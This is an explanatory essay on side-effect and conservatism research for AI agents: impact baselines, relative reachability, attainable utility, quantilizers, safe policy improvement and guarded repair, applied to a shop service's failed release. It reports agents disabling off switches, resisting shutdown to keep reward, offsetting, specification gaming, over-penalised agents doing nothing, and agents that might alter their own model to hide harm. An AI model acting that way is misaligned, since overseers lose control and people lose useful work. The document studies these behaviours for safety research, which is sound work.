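If nothing but the agent ever changes the world, inaction since the start leaves the starting state in place, so the two baselines are the same. They differ when other people are active. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, an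 eaten dish counts as a deviation, so the agent interferes by removing the dish before the customer can eat it. Either inaction baseline already includes the customer eating the sushi, so the agent leaves the dish alone.

Using inaction since the start as the baseline causes a different problem. In another simulation, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting. Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs the penalty only once, because after it has taken the vase off, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is.

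Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, ran similar tests with their own measure of deviation. They added a test in which the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end its task early.

| Baseline | Lets other people's changes happen | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Leaves the off switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | no |
| Inaction since the start | yes | no | yes |
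| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

These agents had a perfect model of their tiny worlds and planned nine steps ahead. An agent that used the stepwise inaction baseline without such a model disabled the off switch.

Stepwise inaction became the usual choice, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it for the same reasons. But Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's real goals. The starting state is a good baseline if people have already arranged things well, and inaction since the start is a good one if processes already under way will do so. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent. An agent called in to repair the shop's service starts from a state that nobody wants, so the assumption behind the starting-state baseline is false,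 at least for the connection limit.

### Measuring the deviation

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under π. E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γᵣ is at most 1, and a lower value makes distant states count for less. When γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

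The simple measure is then 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). Its weakness is that any irreversible change gives the maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state s. Each term is how much harder s is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, or zero if s is easier to reach.

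Suppose the state of a room depends only on whether each of three vases is whole or broken, and nobody can mend a broken vase. There are then 2³ = 8 states, and with all three vases whole the agent can reach every one. After breaking one vase it can reach four, so with γᵣ = 1 the deviation is 4/8 = 0.5. After breaking all three it can reach only one, and the deviation is 7/8. The simple measure is 1 in both cases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the others.

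Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent n auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things it might have been asked to do. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays for changing its ability to pursue them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

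- s is the present state, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect from auxiliary function i if it took action a now and then did its best for that function, with later rewards counting for less. Both sums run over i from 1 to n.
- SCALE removes the effect of the units in which the designer happened to write the auxiliary rewards.
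- r is the task reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, and R_AUP is the reward that the agent actually maximises.

The comparison with ∅ makes this a stepwise inaction baseline. The absolute value bars mean that gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage avoiding shutdown.

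They filled the auxiliary functions with random numbers, and five such functions were enough to prevent side effects in their small worlds. Their explanation is that very different goals depend on the same things. For example, a broken machine hinders every goal that requires it.

### The trade-off between baselines

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the breakage becomes part of the baseline. Researchers correct for this by simulating two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one from the state after the action and one from the state without it. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the measure penalizes the agent when it lets go.

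Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, shows that this correction is not enough. (Vika is Victoria Krakovna, first author of the relative reachability paper.) Suppose a car keeps its speed unless the agent brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. When the agent accelerates, the simulation predicts a collision, and the agent receives the same penalty for it whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so running the red light adds no penalty, but braking might. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the car would never have moved and the pedestrian would be unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

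Braking here is a form of offsetting, since the agent cancels the effect of its own acceleration. Closing the front door after leaving for the shops is another. Vika concludes that offsetting is good or bad depending on whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase from the conveyor belt was the agent's task, while opening the door is only a means of leaving the house.

Repairs involve both kinds of effect. Suppose the shop's agent turns on detailed logging to find the fault, and the logs will fill the disk within a week. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once for the full disk and then has no reason to turn the logging off. Under a baseline of inaction since its arrival, it does have a reason to. But if it is rewarded when an engineer closes the incident, it has the same reason to set the connection limit back to 50 afterwards.

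Vika prefers to keep inaction since the start as the baseline and to reward the agent for every state in which the task remains done. The shop's agent would then earn a reward for each minute without timeouts, and it would lose that reward if it restored the limit of 50. If that isn't practical, the designer can restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward.

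Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three problems with rewarding the finished state. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm in that state. Many tasks have no distinct finish, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph of the environment to let the agent reverse its own effects, except those that follow from reaching the goal. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal.

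The age of a change also matters. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think some short-term offsetting is useful, but warn that undoing old changes can do severe harm because people may have made decisions based on them. If the agent itself had installed the shop's new library a month earlier, and colleagues had since written the returns route to use it, removing the library would break that route.

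### The shop's repairs under different baselines

The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of the shop's repairs. In this illustration, deviation is the number of settings that differ from the baseline, and the retry-and-cache layer counts as one setting. The last column uses the wanted state as its baseline, which is Monday's state plus the three approved changes.

| Action | From Thursday's state | From Monday's state | From the wanted state |
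|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Restore the limit alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Roll back the whole release | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Add the retry-and-cache layer | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Let r be the reward for ending the timeouts and β the penalty for each setting that differs from the baseline. If the baseline is Thursday, when the agent arrived, restoring the limit scores r − β, the full rollback scores r − 4β, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent therefore restores the limit if r is greater than β and otherwise leaves the service broken. If the baseline is Monday, the rollback scores r, restoring the limit scores r − 3β, and doing nothing scores −4β. The rollback then scores highest for any positive β, so removing the security update raises the agent's score. The rollback would still score highest if r were zero and nobody had complained about timeouts.

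Monday's state is one of the three standard baselines, the starting state, for an agent that has been on duty since Monday, but not for one called in on Thursday. If the agent on duty since Monday removes the security update to restore that state, it is behaving like the agent that takes the sushi off the belt. Inaction since Monday would be a better baseline for it, since the engineers would have released their changes anyway.

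Counting settings is crude, and relative reachability would rank these options differently. With γᵣ = 1, it would give every option a penalty of zero if only the settings matter, because the agent can change them all back. It would penalize the full rollback only if the agent's model included what an intruder might do through the reopened security hole.

Counting changes from Thursday also doesn't distinguish restoring the limit from adding the retry-and-cache layer, because each changes one thing. A penalty for impact therefore favours small repairs, whether or not they are anchored, including ones that nobody has ever seen work.

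### What happens by default and what should be

A reader of Vika's post asked whether the baseline should reflect a judgement about what is good, since in some examples it is a good outcome and in others a terrible one. She replied that the baseline represents "what happens by default", not what should happen. It identifies the effects the agent did not cause, so that the agent isn't penalized for them. Specifying what should happen would usually require people to describe each environment separately, which impact measures try to avoid.

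Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the agent harms neither its environment nor itself. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for an agent driving a car.

A repair reference has a different purpose from either kind of baseline. Monday's connection limit is useful because the service worked with it and should work again. Thursday's limit of 50 is the default, and the agent's job is to change it. If an engineer uses Monday's state as an impact baseline, the agent treats three days of colleagues' work as damage.

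*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* separates the amount of change from its value. The paper defines the baseline value as the expected value, by the designer's true preferences, of deploying no agent. An agent that does worse is detrimental. Side-effect research uses a baseline to measure and limit change, whereas this value is a threshold for judging results. Restoring the shop's limit and deleting the customer database would both have more impact than doing nothing, but restoring the limit has a higher value than doing nothing, while deleting the database would have a much lower one.

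### Using both

An agent can use a repair reference and an impact baseline together if it uses them for different purposes. This proposal is an inference from the two literatures. The shop's agent could first use Monday's state to find candidate repairs, then measure each candidate's impact from the state it found on Thursday. The six combinations of old and new settings that end the timeouts have impacts between 1 and 4, and restoring the limit alone has the smallest, so the agent would choose it over the full rollback. The untested retry-and-cache layer would also have an impact of 1, but the reference excludes it because it is not one of these combinations.

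Research on code repair has used a similar arrangement. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted faults in correct solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each. They found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrite more than the fault requires. In these tasks, the smallest edit to the broken program also restores the working version, because the planted fault is the only difference between them.

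Rewarding an agent only for success does not teach it to limit its changes. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes training a model to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for designing circuits, by rewarding only correct results. As training went on, the model's repairs were correct more often, but it also rewrote more of each program. The paper therefore recommends including the size of the edit in training, which is a penalty measured from the program as the agent finds it.

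The combination works badly when the right repair is large. If an intruder has changed hundreds of files on a server, the agent is penalized for each file it restores, and a heavy penalty would lead it to leave most of them alone. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, so the agent could ask a person before proceeding.

### Objections and replies

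When doing nothing is dangerous, a measure that uses inaction as its baseline can miss damage the agent causes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The measure wouldn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Likewise, if the shop's queue would otherwise grow until the service crashed and lost its pending orders, the measure wouldn't penalize an agent for deleting those orders. The designer can replace inaction with a safer default, such as following the road, handing over to a person or acting on a policy that people already trust. But Lindner and colleagues regard safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

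The weight of the penalty is also hard to set. If it is too high the agent does nothing, and if it is too low the agent causes side effects. Designers often start high and reduce the weight until the agent does its task, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, the agent never finished its task when the weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the run and reduced all the auxiliary values to zero, so PENALTY equalled SCALE and a task reward of 1 became 1 − λ. *RLVP* (2026) reports that when an agent was trained with a penalty for breaking rules but no reward for the outcome, its success fell to zero in every run. The paper's remedy is to use the outcome reward to get the agent to do the task, and the penalty only to shape how the agent does it.

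Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. They adapted Turner and colleagues' penalty for language-model agents because the original needs values that are hard to compute, gives no principled way to set the weight and doesn't guarantee a limit on harm. Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score each proposed action and a cautious default, and the penalty is the total difference between the scores. After each action the weight changes as follows:

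λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss from the latest action, between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, an action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.95, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so the agent needs 19 harmless actions to return to its earlier weight. In Overman and Bayati's tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target. But the method learns only from losses that have already happened, so it adjusts too late if the first loss is the deletion of the customer database. It also works only if the cautious default is safe enough.

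In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything. Restoring the connection limit alters the order in which the shop's database answers thousands of requests, and an agent that can predict all these differences may be penalised for every one. This problem gets worse as the agent's predictions improve, so the agent may end up doing nothing. A designer can describe the world more coarsely, for example by the number of orders completed instead of the timing of each request. Lindner and colleagues also favour Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, instead of comparing two exact futures. Chance differences would then mostly cancel out. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

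These penalties also require the agent to model the world well, since it calculates both the baseline and the deviation itself. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent would have an incentive to alter that model to make its actions appear harmless. They also review an argument that an agent could evade some of these measures by acting through another agent.

Finally, the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No penalty weight λ solves this, because a weight high enough to prevent the toxic waste would also shut down the plant. The designer can weight effects differently, but then has to specify what people value, which the penalty was meant to avoid. Some researchers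 try to infer those values from the way people have already arranged the world.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the baseline with a list of permitted changes. Each of its 201 office tasks specifies which messages, calendar entries or support tickets the agent may change, and any other change counts as collateral damage. When a user asks for a reply to a customer's e-mail, the agent may send the reply but may not also comment on the internal ticket about the same fault. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

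For the shop, the permitted change would be setting the connection limit to 500, so a full rollback would include three unauthorised changes. The method doesn't require predicting what would have happened without the agent. But somebody has to list the permitted changes, and when a service fails for an unknown reason, nobody knows yet which setting to include.

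## Rules that keep an agent close to proven behaviour

When nobody can list the permitted changes in advance, a designer can limit the agent to what people have usually done in similar situations. The reference is then a pattern of behaviour rather than a system state. For the shop, it could be the engineers' record of past incidents, showing how often they rolled back a release or restored a single setting, and how each repair turned out.

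### Four meanings of "conservative"

People call such rules conservative, but Turner and colleagues used the same word for their impact penalty, which ignores past practice. A conservative repair can be one that:

- **changes little**, which is what impact penalties reward;
- **changes things reversibly**, so that the agent can go back if it was wrong;
- **repeats what people have done before**;
- **avoids the worst case**, even if another repair would probably do better.

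*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) treats related aims as separate research problems, including limiting side effects and designing agents that stop once they have done well enough.

In the shop, each meaning can favour a different repair. Suppose the agent suspects that somebody lowered the connection limit on purpose, to leave room for a payment service on the same database. Suppose also that, as a fourth option, it can leave the limit at 50 and turn away 150 of the 400 requests each second, so that the other 250 get prompt answers.

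| Meaning | Repair it can favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing little | Restore the limit alone | Only one number changes |
| Changing reversibly | Add the retry-and-cache layer | Engineers can switch it off, but payments lost in an overloaded database may be gone for good |
| Repeating past practice | Roll back the whole release | The team has done this after most bad releases |
| Avoiding the worst case | Turn away 150 requests a second | 250 requests a second get answers whether or not payments need the database |

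The rollback is conservative only in that it repeats past practice, though many engineers would consider it the cautious choice. It changes four things, raises the limit to 500 just as the first repair does, and reopens a security hole that an intruder could use to copy orders.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote that research agenda, proposed the quantilizer for agents whose measure of success is imperfect. The shop's agent might rate repairs by the share of requests that get a reply in time. If it maximised this rating, it could return an empty page to every customer, since that needs no database connection.

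A quantilizer chooses at random among the highest-rated actions that a trusted source might take. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses a definition in which D(a) is the probability that people would take action a, U(a) is the action's rating, and q is a fraction between 0 and 1. The agent keeps the highest-rated actions that together make up a fraction q of D. It chooses each of these with probability D(a)/q, except for an action on the boundary, which gets the remaining probability.

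Here is an invented example with q = 0.1.

| Repair | Rating U | Engineers' choice D | Quantilizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return empty pages | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Restore the limit alone | 9 | 29% | 90% |
| Roll back the release | 7 | 60% | 0% |
| Add the retry-and-cache layer | 6 | 10% | 0% |

Returning empty pages accounts for one of the top ten percentage points, and restoring the limit accounts for the other nine. A maximiser would always return empty pages.

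No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If c(a) is a cost that the rating leaves out, and c(a) is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. With q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of the engineers' own choices. If empty pages lose the shop $10,000 and the other repairs have no hidden cost, the engineers' choices cost $100 on average, the quantilizer's $1,000 and the maximiser's $10,000. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

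The guarantee assumes that ten times the engineers' average hidden harm would still be acceptable. Carey shows that it also requires a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose engineers save a checkpoint whenever they roll back, and the delay lowers the rating. The quantilizer in the table never rolls back, so it wouldn't save those checkpoints, which may have been making up for the engineers' other mistakes. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the engineers exactly gives a guarantee.

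A repair usually takes several steps, and if the agent quantilizes each one separately, the factor of ten multiplies with each step. Three harmful steps in a row could become 10³ = 1,000 times as likely as when engineers choose them. The agent can keep the factor at ten by quantilizing once over complete plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the measured reward differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the measured reward exploited this difference in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But in two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of people.

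### Copying the old policy where records are thin

Safe policy improvement, unlike a quantilizer, learns from how past actions turned out. The agent receives a fixed set of records from an old policy and, without trying anything in the real world, must find a new policy that is very probably at least about as good as the old one.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, keep a new policy close to the old one by counting how often the records contain each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. All the remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the best estimated result.

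Suppose the shop has records of 100 incidents in which timeouts followed a release, and the threshold is 15.

| Action | Records | Old policy | Success so far | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the release | 70 | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| Restore one setting | 20 | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Restart the database | 10 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Add a retry-and-cache layer | 0 | 0% | unknown | 0% |

Restarting the database has worked every time, but ten records are too few for the agent to do it more often than the old policy did. The agent never adds the cache layer because the engineers never did. A variant of this rule lets the agent take a poorly recorded action less often than the old policy did, but not more often. The variant has no formal guarantee, though it usually did better than the original rule in Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

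The original version guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the new policy's performance is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)) − G

- V is the largest total reward possible, and γ is the discount on later rewards.
- N is the threshold.
- |X| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions.
- G is how much better the new policy looks in the records.

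The agent needs to know the old policy, though *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can be estimated from the records. The old policy doesn't have to be good, but the records have to describe the world the agent will act in. Incidents from before the shop replaced its database might therefore mislead the agent.

The guarantee is very weak at the thresholds people use. In one test, Laroche and colleagues used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and γ = 0.95. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, but the total reward could not exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. The support for such thresholds comes from experiments.

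In the grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers generated records and trained new policies 100,000 times. A learner without the copying rule improved on the old policy on average, but fairly often learned a disastrous policy because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the records. With a threshold of 20, the copying rule was safe even in the worst 1% of runs. Another method, which chose the policy with the best worst case, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most records, instead of pursuing the goal.

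### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has many models of how the world might work, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. At every step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their probabilities add up to more than β.
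2. It finds the plan whose value is highest in the worst of those models. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act.
4. It asks the mentor to act if X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

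Suppose the shop's agent assigns probability 0.80 to the limit of 50 being a typo and 0.15 to the limit protecting the payment service. A plan's value is the share of requests answered. Restoring the limit is worth 1 if 50 is a typo and 0 if the database then fails. Turning requests away is worth 250/400 = 0.625 in both cases. With β = 0.75, the agent considers only the typo model and prefers to restore the limit. With β = 0.9, it considers both models and prefers to turn requests away.

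The agent may then ask for help. If it draws the typo model and a mentor who would restore the limit, X is 1, so it asks for help when Z is below 0.375. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of this is about 19%. The agent makes a new draw at each step, so if the fault continues, it will probably ask for help eventually.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. Their proof uses a model identical to the true world except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until the event happens, the agent can't rule this model out. If β is high enough to include the model, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

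If the agent initially assigns that model probability p, the guarantee holds for the agent's whole lifetime with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/p. When p = 0.001, this lower bound reaches 99% at β = 0.99999.

In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but the proof gives no time limit for either result. The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy. The designer must also trust the mentor not to cause the event. The full method is practical only with very simple models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a form of pessimism for language models that needs less computation and lowers the scores of answers unlike those the model usually gives.

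The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event. The shop ran the old library on Monday, so reopening its security hole would not be a first occurrence. The theorem therefore doesn't stop the agent from rolling back the release. But a good repair that nobody has tried is new, so a very pessimistic agent would leave its first use to the mentor.

### When the trusted policy produced the fault

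These rules limit how far an agent can depart from a policy, so they can preserve that policy's mistakes. Suppose the engineers mistype a setting in one release out of 200. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that learned from them could make such mistakes in up to one in 20 releases. Baseline bootstrapping guarantees only that overall performance will not fall much, so the typos may continue. If the engineer who dropped the zero is also the mentor, they may tell the agent that 50 is correct when it asks about the limit.

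Caution is also less useful when the old policy is bad. Laroche and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated problems with old policies of varying quality. When the old policy was poor, the learner without the copying rule was safer and did better on average, because almost any change was an improvement. The copying rule made the other learner too cautious when there were few records, but that learner caught up with more data.

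The policy that caused a fault need not be the one that guides its repair. The shop's engineers may be careless when they type settings but careful when they handle incidents. Monday's state can also expose an error that the engineers would repeat, because its limit of 500 contradicts the new one. (These are inferences; the papers do not discuss configuration faults.)

An agent often has only a learned imitation of the people it is meant to follow. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitation may not keep the agent close to the people. Suppose engineers would never delete the customer database, but the imitation has too little data to rule this out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitation exactly will sometimes delete the database. The problem is worst in new situations, where the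 imitation is least certain and an agent seeking reward can exploit that uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitation that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical way to test it.

### GuardedRepair

An agent can also keep an existing result unless there is good evidence for replacing it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a form of this rule in which a new policy replaces the old one only if there is high statistical confidence that it is better. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a similar test to decide how many candidate answers a language model should generate before choosing one.

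Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, applies the idea to single answers. His system, GuardedRepair, starts with a language model's solution to an arithmetic word problem and aims to fix as many wrong answers as possible while breaking almost no right ones:

1. Fixed rules look for signs of trouble, such as a false equation or a number attached to the wrong object. If they find none, the answer stays.
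2. Otherwise, a stronger model proposes up to three repairs, using the first solution and a hint about the suspected error.
3. Further rules check each proposal, including whether a written calculation supports its final answer.
4. The first proposal to pass replaces the old answer. If none passes, the old answer stays.

The main test used 1,319 problems, of which the first model had answered 58 wrongly.

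| Method | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer | 0 | 0 | 95.60% |
| Solve every problem again with the stronger model | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Solve only the suspicious problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Solve suspicious problems up to three times, with checks | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| GuardedRepair | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

The last two methods made the same number of calls to the stronger model and used the same checks. They differed in whether that model saw the first solution and the hint, so comparing them is close to comparing a repair of existing work with a fresh start. But the gap between them may be partly chance, since GuardedRepair's results varied in three more runs. It fixed 19, 13 and 12 wrong answers and broke zero, one and two right ones.

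The stronger model corrected 25 of the 58 wrong answers, but the checks rejected eight of these corrections. In one case, the system kept the wrong answer, 31, instead of the correct one, 525, because of a warning about how the solution used its numbers.

Keeping the old answer by default works well here because 95.6% of the old answers were right. When the stronger model solved everything again, it corrected 22% of the wrong answers and broke 3.7% of the right ones. If those rates stayed the same, solving everything again would raise accuracy once more than about 14% of the old answers were wrong. (This is a calculation from Xia's figures, and the rates would probably change with harder problems.)

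The shop's service is already failing, so its agent can't keep everything as it is, but it can apply the rule to each setting and keep Thursday's value unless a test supports replacing it. Tests on a copy of the service under Thursday's traffic would support restoring only the limit. The copy would need to include the payment service, or the tests couldn't show whether 500 connections leave the payment service enough room.

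## The argument for restoring first

GuardedRepair keeps an old answer unless its checks support a new one. The argument for restoring first applies a similar presumption to a broken system: an agent should return it to a state that worked unless it has good evidence for a different repair. The argument has four premises:

1. A state that worked is evidence about a whole combination of settings, including ones that nobody thought to examine.
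2. The fault probably lies in the difference set.
3. A return to that state is easier to check and to reverse than a new design.
4. The agent's own model of the system is less reliable than this evidence.

If all four premises hold, restoring should be the default. The argument combines claims from several sources, none of which contains the whole argument. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* supports the second premise. Hilton's case for rolling back first relies on the third and part of the fourth, and Traugott and Brown's case for repeating changes in their tested order is close to the first.

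### What a working state is evidence of

The English writer G.K. Chesterton gave a well-known version of the first premise in 1929. In the passage, reprinted in the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*, a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to think, and to ask again once he knows what the fence is for. Chesterton's reason, quoted in Muehlenberg's *On Chesterton's Fence* (2022), is that the fence "did not grow there" and sleepwalkers or escaped lunatics are unlikely to have built it, so somebody must have thought it would do some good.

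Chesterton's rule allows people to remove a fence once they understand why it is there. The rule protects Thursday's limit of 50 as much as Monday's limit of 500, because somebody set that limit too. An agent that follows the rule has to find out why the limit was lowered before it restores 500, whereas Google's engineers roll back before they investigate. The conflict is smaller if the agent keeps a checkpoint, since it can then return the limit to 50. But if the lower limit was protecting a payment service, payments may fail in the meantime.

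Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn a similar idea into a calculation. Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot can see that the vase is whole, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so it infers that she cares about vases. The method works as follows:

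1. Let θ stand for what Alice might care about, expressed as a weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
2. For each θ, calculate p(s₀ | θ), the probability that somebody with those preferences would leave the room in its present state s₀. This means adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there, on the assumption that Alice usually, but not always, chooses what suits her best.
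3. Choose the θ that makes s₀ most probable.
4. Add the resulting reward to the reward for the task, with a weight λ to balance the two.

The evidence gets stronger the longer something has survived. Suppose Alice would break the vase on one trip in five if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. After one trip, an intact vase is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. After 20 trips, it is 1 / 0.8²⁰, or about 87 times as likely. Similarly, if the shop's limit of 500 has survived 40 releases in which engineers edited the same file, it is much better evidence of what they want than a limit that has lasted a few hours.

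Shah and colleagues compared this method with a penalty for any change from the state in which the robot starts.

| Simulated world | Robot penalised for any change | Robot that infers what Alice wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Vase in the direct path | avoids it | avoids it |
| Toy train moving on a track | breaks the train to keep it in one place | leaves the train alone |
| Basket with two apples in it, near apple trees | does nothing | picks more apples |
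| Train that needs a new battery | lets it run down | puts in a battery |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | avoids it | breaks it |

The train and battery example shows why an agent should not simply copy old values. One battery was already gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice would rather use up batteries than let the train stop. The far-away vase's survival is no evidence that Alice cared about it, because she never had occasion to walk that way and it would have been whole regardless. Old settings and old code can also survive just because nobody had occasion to touch them.

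The method needs to know how the world works and which features might matter, and in these tests people supplied both. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed this requirement by training models to simulate the past. Its algorithm learned to reproduce a skill in simulated robots from a single state. That state came from a robot already performing the skill as well as possible, so it resembles Monday's state more than Thursday's.

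A repair agent also has the problem that the state it finds contains the fault. Shah and colleagues expect the inferred preferences to favour keeping things as they are, while the task usually requires a change. They simply add the inferred reward to the task reward, and suggest that a robot might do better to ask the human about the conflict.

### Status quo bias

A preference for Monday's state could also be mere habit. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey in which two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less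 reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord accept that single studies like this could have other explanations, but think the evidence as a whole suggests the bias is widespread.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test for status quo bias applies to anything that can vary continuously. If someone thinks that raising a value would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why the present value is better than its neighbours on both sides, since few values are.

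Nobody could defend the shop's limit of 500 in this way, because the service needs about 80 connections and 400 would probably work as well. But the first premise survives the test, since it claims only that 500 was enough. The test counts against the stronger belief that Monday's state is how the service ought to be. An agent with that belief would go on restoring that state after the fault had gone.

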